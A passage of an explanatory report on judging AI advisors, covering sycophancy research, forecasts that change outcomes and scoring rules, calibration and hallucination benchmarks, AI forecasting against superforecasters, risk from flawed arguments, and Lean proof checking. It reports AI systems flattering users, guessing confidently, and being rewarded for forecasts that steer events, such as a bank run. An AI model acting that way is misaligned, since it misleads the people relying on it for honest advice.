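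OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at launch and went by the users' approval.

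The tendency may begin before approval training, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their scores were already at least 92% as high as their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Developers often take the example answers from existing models, so some of the flattery could come from those models. Fixing one stage of training may therefore not cure sycophancy. This changes little for the person asking, since the finished models agree too readily wherever the tendency begins.

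Askers can control how they word a question. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into 11 versions, giving 440 prompts. Some asked whether soft pasta was worse than firm pasta, for instance, while others asserted that it was, with varying conviction. Two AI graders scored three leading models' replies for agreement, flattery and similar faults. Plain questions drew almost no sycophancy, and the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Replies became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

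Part of that gap may come from how it was measured, because a model can hardly agree excessively with someone who has stated no view. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment does not show that neutral wording makes replies more accurate.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, avoided AI graders by having 106 models answer yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that any preference a model had for one option would cancel out. When users said they had already settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models.

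Sounding unsure did not protect users either. Agreement was 27 points higher when the sentence ended with "maybe?" than with "right?", a phrase that many recent models resist. Even among neutral questions, the rate of yes answers varied from 71% for "Should I go with Luna?" to 48% for "Is Luna the better choice?" and 31% when the question also named the other option.

The wheat ministry could therefore ask its advisor to compare one variety, five varieties and no change, judged by the harvest over twenty years. It should not ask the advisor to confirm that a single variety is the right choice. It also has to keep its preference out of everything else the advisor sees. A memo with the minister's enthusiastic notes would reveal that preference, and so would an earlier conversation that the system remembers. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. An official who doesn't know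 what the minister wants is a good person to write the question.

Reading the advisor's reasoning is a poor way to detect flattery, because the reasoning often shows no trace of the user's opinion. A better test is to ask the question twice in separate conversations, once claiming to favour the plan and once claiming to oppose it. If the recommendation changes to match the claimed opinion, the ministry should ignore both replies. If it stays the same, the ministry's stated opinion did not produce it, though it may still be wrong.

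Sycophantic advice can be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the reverse. On tasks with correct answers, the chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate.

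Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned from the information and allowed for the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, users benefited less. This is reassuring about everyday decisions, where users have had plenty of practice and mistakes do little harm. A ministry choosing the nation's wheat has neither advantage, and its staff may flatter the minister as much as the chatbot does.

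### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI advisor how likely savers are to rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month, and will publish the answer. If the published figure is below 30%, most savers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 30% or more, they panic and the chance is 98%. The advisor can therefore give either of two accurate forecasts, 10% or 98%, but publishing the second ruins the bank.

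A common way to score forecasts is the quadratic loss, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Lower is better. For an accurate forecast p, the expected loss is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This gives 0.09 for the forecast of 10% and about 0.02 for the forecast of 98%. If training rewards a low loss and the advisor can take its own influence into account, the forecast that destroys the bank scores better. The advisor can give that forecast without any hostility toward the bank and without saying anything false. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that an oracle scored on accuracy gains by making the world more predictable. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues adopted a rule for their Predictor that training must never reward a prediction for its effects.

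A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely this is when an oracle has real influence over a market. In an epidemic, an advisor might have no accurate figure to publish. If people stay at home whenever the published chance of an outbreak is at least 50%, the true chance might fall to 5%. If they go out whenever the published chance is lower, the true chance might rise to 90%.

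In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the earlier study of boxed oracles, and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs to deal with these incentives. The first is the counterfactual oracle, which people score only when they have not read its answer:

1. The oracle makes its forecast.
2. A random device hides the forecast from everyone in, say, one case out of twenty.
3. In the hidden cases, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast.
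4. In the other cases, people read and use the forecast, and nobody scores it.

A hidden forecast cannot frighten savers, so if the chance of a run is 10% when no forecast appears, the oracle scores best by forecasting 10%. That forecast stays accurate when the newspaper publishes it in the other nineteen cases, because 10% is too low to cause panic.

The design has several drawbacks. It predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction, which may not be what the reader wants to know. In the epidemic example it would forecast 90%, which is a useful warning but a poor guide to how many hospital beds the country will need once people have heeded it. The users must also give up some answers at random, perhaps including the one they needed most. And the design can't be used for plans, because somebody must be able to observe the outcome without using the answer, and a wheat plan that nobody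 reads never produces a harvest to score.

Other oracles can also make the arrangement fail. If a rival newspaper publishes its own oracle's forecast while the first oracle's forecast is hidden, savers may panic anyway, and the first oracle will score best by predicting the panic. Finally, the oracle must treat each question separately, because one that tried to improve its scores over many questions could use its published answers to make later hidden cases easier to predict.

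Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people have written in advance. A choice among eight answers carries three bits of information, far too little for a persuasive speech or a disguised computer program. This design can be scored on answers that people read and follow, so it can rank the wheat plans. But people must already have put the right plan on the list, and every plan on the list must be safe to follow. Limiting the answers also doesn't remove the incentive in the bank example. If the list contains only 10% and 98%, the oracle still scores best by choosing 98%.

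Another approach is to look for a better scoring rule. Forecasters usually work under a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for an honest report. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated the necessary assumption in 1956, which is that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that without this assumption proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

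They can also reward false forecasts. Suppose savers react gradually, so that the chance of a run is 35% plus half the figure the newspaper publishes. The only accurate forecast is 70%, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.21. If the advisor says 100% instead, the chance of a run rises to 85%, but the advisor's expected loss falls to 0.15, which is a better score.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest report earns the best score when forecasts have no influence. They also simulated 948 randomly generated situations with five possible outcomes each. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

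Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution for cases with only two outcomes, such as a run or no run. If the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can affect the outcome, some scoring rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. But such a rule penalises errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others, so a system trained on it might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. When several forecasts would be accurate, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be arbitrarily close to the truth.

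They suggest changing the training procedure as well as the score. At each step, the procedure treats the last outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, giving the system no credit for influencing that outcome. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In their version of the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if made. Training that starts a little below 60% ends at 10%, and training that starts a little above it ends at 90%. Training no longer rewards the system for steering towards the disaster, but it may still end there by accident.

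*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes making two forecasters compete. Each receives a score only for how far it beats the other, so they gain nothing jointly from a more predictable world.

Without waiting for any of these designs, the newspaper can ask an advisor how the chance of a run would vary with the figure it published, and keep the reply private while it decides what to print. An advisor that understood the savers would report the threshold at 30%, and the editor could then truthfully publish 10%. But the newspaper can publish only one figure, so nobody will learn whether the advisor was right about the others.

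## Deciding how far to trust the advisor's stated confidence

If an advisor puts the chance of a bank run this month at 10%, the outcome will not show whether the estimate was right, because a run and no run are both compatible with 10%. To judge how far to trust such an estimate, people have to compare many similar forecasts with what happened or, if there are none, examine the argument behind the estimate.

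### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weather forecaster's average forecast should, at a minimum, equal the share of days on which it rains. But where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster could meet this requirement by announcing 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one. Under a stricter standard that the statistician Philip Dawid set in 1982, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the same should hold for every other figure.

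The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the quadratic loss from the bank example, averaged over many forecasts. A perfect score is zero, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Suppose a port asks an advisor how likely each of ten ships is to arrive on time, and the advisor gives five ships a 90% chance and five a 20% chance.

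| Stated chance | Outcome | Ships | Squared gap per ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | On time | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 90% | Late | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 20% | On time | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | Late | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The totals add up to 1.65, so the Brier score is 0.165. A single confident miss accounts for about half of it.

To check calibration, the port sorts the forecasts into bands and compares each band with what happened. In the 20% band, one ship in five was on time, which matches the forecast exactly. In the 90% band, four in five (80%) were on time, which looks overconfident, but five ships are far too few to tell. Even if each ship really had a 90% chance of being on time, at least one of the five would be late 41% of the time. With 500 ships in the band, the result would rarely differ from 90% by more than three percentage points through chance alone, so 80% would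 be clear evidence of overconfidence.

The score also separates calibration from knowledge. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.165 = 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25

Uncertainty is the score someone would get if they knew only that half of the ships arrive on time. Resolution measures how well the advisor separated the punctual ships from the late ones. The two bands had on-time rates of 80% and 20%, each 0.3 away from the overall rate of 50%, so resolution is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the advisor stated in each band and the band's actual on-time rate.

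An advisor that answered 50% for every ship would have had no calibration error, but it would also have had no resolution, so it would not have helped in deciding which berth to keep free. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor resolution. If a long record shows that an advisor's 90% means 80%, its users can make that adjustment themselves, but they can't get knowledge from the advisor that it doesn't have.

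### Why models guess

An advisor that does not know something should say so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Any model that can write statements can also be used to sort them into true and false, by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a model's probabilities fit its training text, its rate of false statements will be at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, are impossible to sort because they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear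 there exactly once, the model will probably get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for admitting ignorance, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

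Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at all 40, gets ten right by luck and scores 70. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard despite making 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

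Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the test instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence p then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 50% a mistake costs one point, and with a target of 90% it costs nine. Users can borrow the idea by telling an advisor how sure it must be before it answers, though only a record of its answers will show whether it complies.

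This argument explains why guessing survives training, but not how much of the guessing comes from grading. It is consistent with an older result that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also rewards many things besides test scores, including the agreeable answers discussed earlier.

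### What the "hallucination rate" counts

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does distinguish ignorance from error. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

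wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to get right. Multiplying this rate by the share of all questions that the model fails to get right gives the overall error rate.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at maximum effort. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right than Astra, whose 59% rate does not mean that most of its answers were false. The next table combines Artificial Analysis' current figures for Fable with the October results in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

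| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Astra's accuracy lies between those of Fable and Opus, so it gave wrong answers to somewhere between 12% and 20% of all questions.

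If hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, it can rise even as the model improves. A model that gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 20% (10 of 50). If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes no more mistakes than before.

Which of these models is the best advisor depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Fable leads with a score of 67. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, Fable, Carbon and Argon have almost the same score, in the low forties. With nine points, the penalty for a 90% confidence target, Argon leads with about 30 and Fable drops to about −30. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because the models answered without any information about these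 penalties and might have declined more questions with it.

Performance has improved quickly. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, only three leading models scored above zero under the one-point penalty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The current version is harder, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In the firm's main index, a low hallucination rate counts for 5% of the score and accuracy on the same test counts for 10%. This weighting is the kind of reform Kalai and colleagues wanted, because a model that doesn't know 40% of the answers does better by admitting it than by guessing every time.

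Someone choosing an advisor should look up the exact setting as well as the model's name. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium. The test shows only whether a model declines factual questions it can't answer, not whether events to which it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

### AI forecasters against human ones

ForecastBench tests the probabilities that AI systems give for events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the systems cannot have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, and others from databases of share prices, economic figures and armed conflicts. The benchmark compares the systems with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

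In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system was Cassi AI's, which breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

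"Caught up" here means that the difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%, so the data fit equal accuracy less well but don't rule it out.

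Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. In April, when claims of parity rested only on the database questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Cassi's system closed that gap within three months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the very best humans were still slightly ahead and would lose their lead in about six months.

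On market questions, the forecasters receive the current market price, which is itself a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done better than repeating that price. After allowing for the number of tests, none had, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Much of their score on these questions may therefore come from the market price, and a ministry asking about its fungus has no such price.

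A trustworthy record consists of forecasts stored before the outcomes were known. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an AI system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. But the system made its forecasts after the events, using web searches that might have revealed some of the outcomes, so its small lead is weak evidence that it forecasts better.

The best AI systems are probably about as good as the best humans at answering ForecastBench questions. An organisation can reasonably use their forecasts to plan for next quarter's grain price.

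### From ordinary questions to unprecedented ones

An advisor's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence about its reliability on an unprecedented one, partly because a record is an average. Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 forecasts at 90% confidence. Of these, 990 concern prices and elections, and 891 of them (90%) come true. The other ten concern events with no precedent, and all ten are wrong. The overall success rate is 89.1%, so nobody checking only that rate would notice the failures on unprecedented events.

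Errors are also most likely on the unprecedented questions. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike the training data among the known causes of false answers. Their example is a variation on an old riddle, which asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model trained on more familiar wording may get it wrong. That error is easy to correct, but a question about a new pathogen or a new kind of weapon may differ from everything in the training data in ways that no one recognises.

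Very small risks are also hard to confirm by observation. If nothing has gone wrong in n similar cases, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 safe cases, the risk could still be one in 1,000. Confirming that a risk is no higher than one in a billion would take about three billion cases without a failure.

The Brier score also does little to penalise this kind of mistake. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is one in 1,000 and the advisor puts it at one in a billion. Its expected score is only about 0.000001 worse than if it had given the true risk, so a developer who trains or selects models on Brier scores has almost no reason to fix the error. But an organisation that takes 1,000 such risks can expect one disaster on average, when its advisor led it to expect practically none. Logarithmic scoring penalises the mistake more heavily,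 but only if a disaster turns up among the test questions.

### When the argument behind the number is wrong

An advisor that puts a risk at one in a billion can't have learned the figure by counting cases. It has an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to the probability. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

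P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The advisor's figure is only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, that the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, and that the risk would be 1% if there were a flaw. The result is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A smaller number from the advisor would change nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes an extreme case. That study (2017) recounts how the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a planet-eating black hole, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure.

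The values in the second term are hard to estimate. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make mistakes in other work. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Careful people can easily miss such slips. Kalai and colleagues' own paper gives the penalty for a 75% confidence target as two points, where their formula gives three, though this doesn't affect their argument.

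The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A safety study for an earlier American collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to establish. The study did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Two researchers pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower risk.

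This outcome shows that a flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion. P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, may be very small, but it is the probability people know least about. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument showing that it was that low.

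If the stated risk is 10%, a mistake could just as well have made it too high as too low, and the correction hardly matters anyway. But a stated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own correction, which in their example raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that this correction was wrong, the best estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

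### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and treated lithium-7 as practically inert. In the actual explosion, fast neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, and Ord and colleagues attribute most of the energy to it.

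The designers had given a range for the bomb's yield, as careful forecasters should, but the range covered only the uncertainty inside their model, which left out a reaction. The highest estimate was twice the lowest, yet it was still 7 million tonnes below the actual yield. Checking the arithmetic again would have confirmed the prediction, because the arithmetic was correct. An AI advisor that had read everything the designers knew might have stated its confidence to two decimal places, and would probably have left out the same reaction.

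Ord and colleagues distinguish failures in an argument's calculations, model and theory. Calculations fail when someone makes a slip, as when NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model fails when it omits something important that existing theory could have covered, such as lithium-7. A theory can fail because it is itself incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within. These distinctions help a user decide where to look for flaws. An advisor can recheck its sums in seconds, but a claim that it has done so should reduce the estimated chance of a flaw only by the part that comes from calculation.

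An independent second argument for the same conclusion helps more. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that small black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have.

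### When to use the number

A record of outcomes has an advantage over any argument, because it already includes the effect of flaws. If an advisor's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, the failures include the cases in which its reasoning was bad. The following rule builds on that:

- **With a record:** use the stated probability as it stands if the advisor has a long enough record on the same kind of question, made before the outcomes were known.
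- **Without one:** estimate P(X | not A) × P(not A) from evidence other than the advisor's own assurance. The true risk can't be lower than this product. Use the stated probability only if the decision would be the same with the product in its place.
- **If the decision would change:** the stated probability is not a reason to go ahead.

To support a claimed risk of one in 100, an advisor's record must include about 300 similar cases without a failure. A claimed risk of one in a million requires about three million cases, so almost no claim about a catastrophe will pass this test. The past questions must also resemble the new one in ways that affect the advisor's accuracy. For example, a record of private forecasts of bank runs is a poor guide to forecasts that a newspaper will print, since printing them can change what savers do.

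The port can plan its berths around the advisor's 90% because it has 500 scored forecasts. The ministry with the engineered fungus can't check its advisor this way, because nobody has a record on such releases. Suppose the advisor puts the chance of killing most wild bees at one in ten million, and the ministry would release the fungus at any risk below one in 10,000. If arguments about new organisms are flawed one time in 20, and a flaw would mean a one in 50 chance of losing the bees, the risk is at least one in 1,000. That is ten times what the ministry would accept, so it can't release the fungus based on the advisor's number. An AI company should apply the same test when it receives a very confident assurance that its next model is safe.

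The rule does not always favour caution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is just one of the options, and people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. If the pest threatens a famine, the ministry must be as suspicious of the famine forecast as of the assurance about bees, and then compare two rough figures. Limiting the first release to one small island would make the choice depend much less on either figure.

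## Checking the answer

An agriculture ministry that can't rely on its advisor's stated confidence can still examine the answer. How much it learns from this depends on the kind of answer.

| Best available check | Example of an answer | What passing the check shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | This program never sets a drug dose above the limit. | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. | The formal statement may not say what people meant. |
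| Experiment | The fungus does not harm bees. | It did not harm these bees, here, during the trial. | It may harm other species, or take longer to do so. |
| Expert review | A blockade would make the other side negotiate. | Competent people looked for mistakes and found none. | They may have lacked the time or knowledge to find them. |
| No agreed method | People living in 1,000 years matter as much as we do. | Some readers find the argument convincing. | Nobody agrees on what would count as a mistake. |

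Most advice mixes these kinds. The case for releasing the fungus includes a calculation of how far the spores travel, a claim about bees, a guess about what farmers will do and a judgement about how many bees a harvest is worth. The ministry should check each part separately, as strictly as that part allows, because even a flawless calculation of how far the spores travel doesn't show that the claim about bees is true.

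### Whether checking is easier than producing

Finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer than multiplying 89 by 97 to check them. In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that in most fields it is similarly easier to check work than to produce it. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to write. Leike therefore hoped that people could leave much of alignment research to AI systems and concentrate on judging the results.

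John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that this is not always true. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so checking whether someone else's program stops can be much harder than writing one that does.

Wentworth also used the example of single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air out of the window and so draw warm air in from outside. Two-hose models avoid this, but single-hose ones sell well and get good reviews because buyers feel cold air from the vent and don't know what else to measure. Even if a cheap, simple machine is a reasonable purchase, buyers who never knew about the leak would have chosen well only by luck. Wentworth argues that people who don't understand a problem can't safely hand it to an expert,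 because they can't tell a good expert from one who merely sounds plausible.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the answer comes with evidence that is easy to check. A customer who wants a program that stops can also ask for a proof that it stops, and refuse any program without one. Evidence is also easy to check for the factors of 8,633, since anyone can multiply two small numbers, but not for the claim that the fungus will never wipe out a species of bee. A single extinction would refute that claim, but no number of healthy colonies would prove it. Most assurances of safety are claims of this kind, including assurances that a new AI model has no hidden objective.

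Even where checking is easier, it may not catch enough errors. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors in a tenth of the time it took to write the answer are doing well by most standards. But in the earlier example of 1,000 grave decisions, reviewers this good still left the organisation with a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the strictest check. In a formal proof, the author spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, in a language a computer can read. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Its core is a fairly small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones.

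Formal proofs used to take too much work for everyday use. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

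On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

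About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. A sign error is the kind of mistake that tired readers miss and Lean's kernel catches every time. Three withdrawals out of 722 is low, but that figure includes only the fatal errors that somebody found within a day.

Lean can't tell whether the statement it has checked is the one that people care about. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and leave it to humans. The mathematics blog Xena has a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and someone might enter it in Lean as follows:

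for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failed attempt would alert the author.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one into the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. The altered statement requires only that the sum of two primes minus the target equals zero. For a target of 20, the primes 3 and 3 pass because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. Six different kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true. Karazoupis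 tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 and 3 gave the correct sum for only one of them, the number 6.

Anyone who tried the number 20 would have found this trick, but other statements are much harder to inspect. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To know what the proof establishes, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

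Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. In December OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spheres. A formal proof establishes that at least one "exotic" sphere exists, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers go further and say there are infinitely many.

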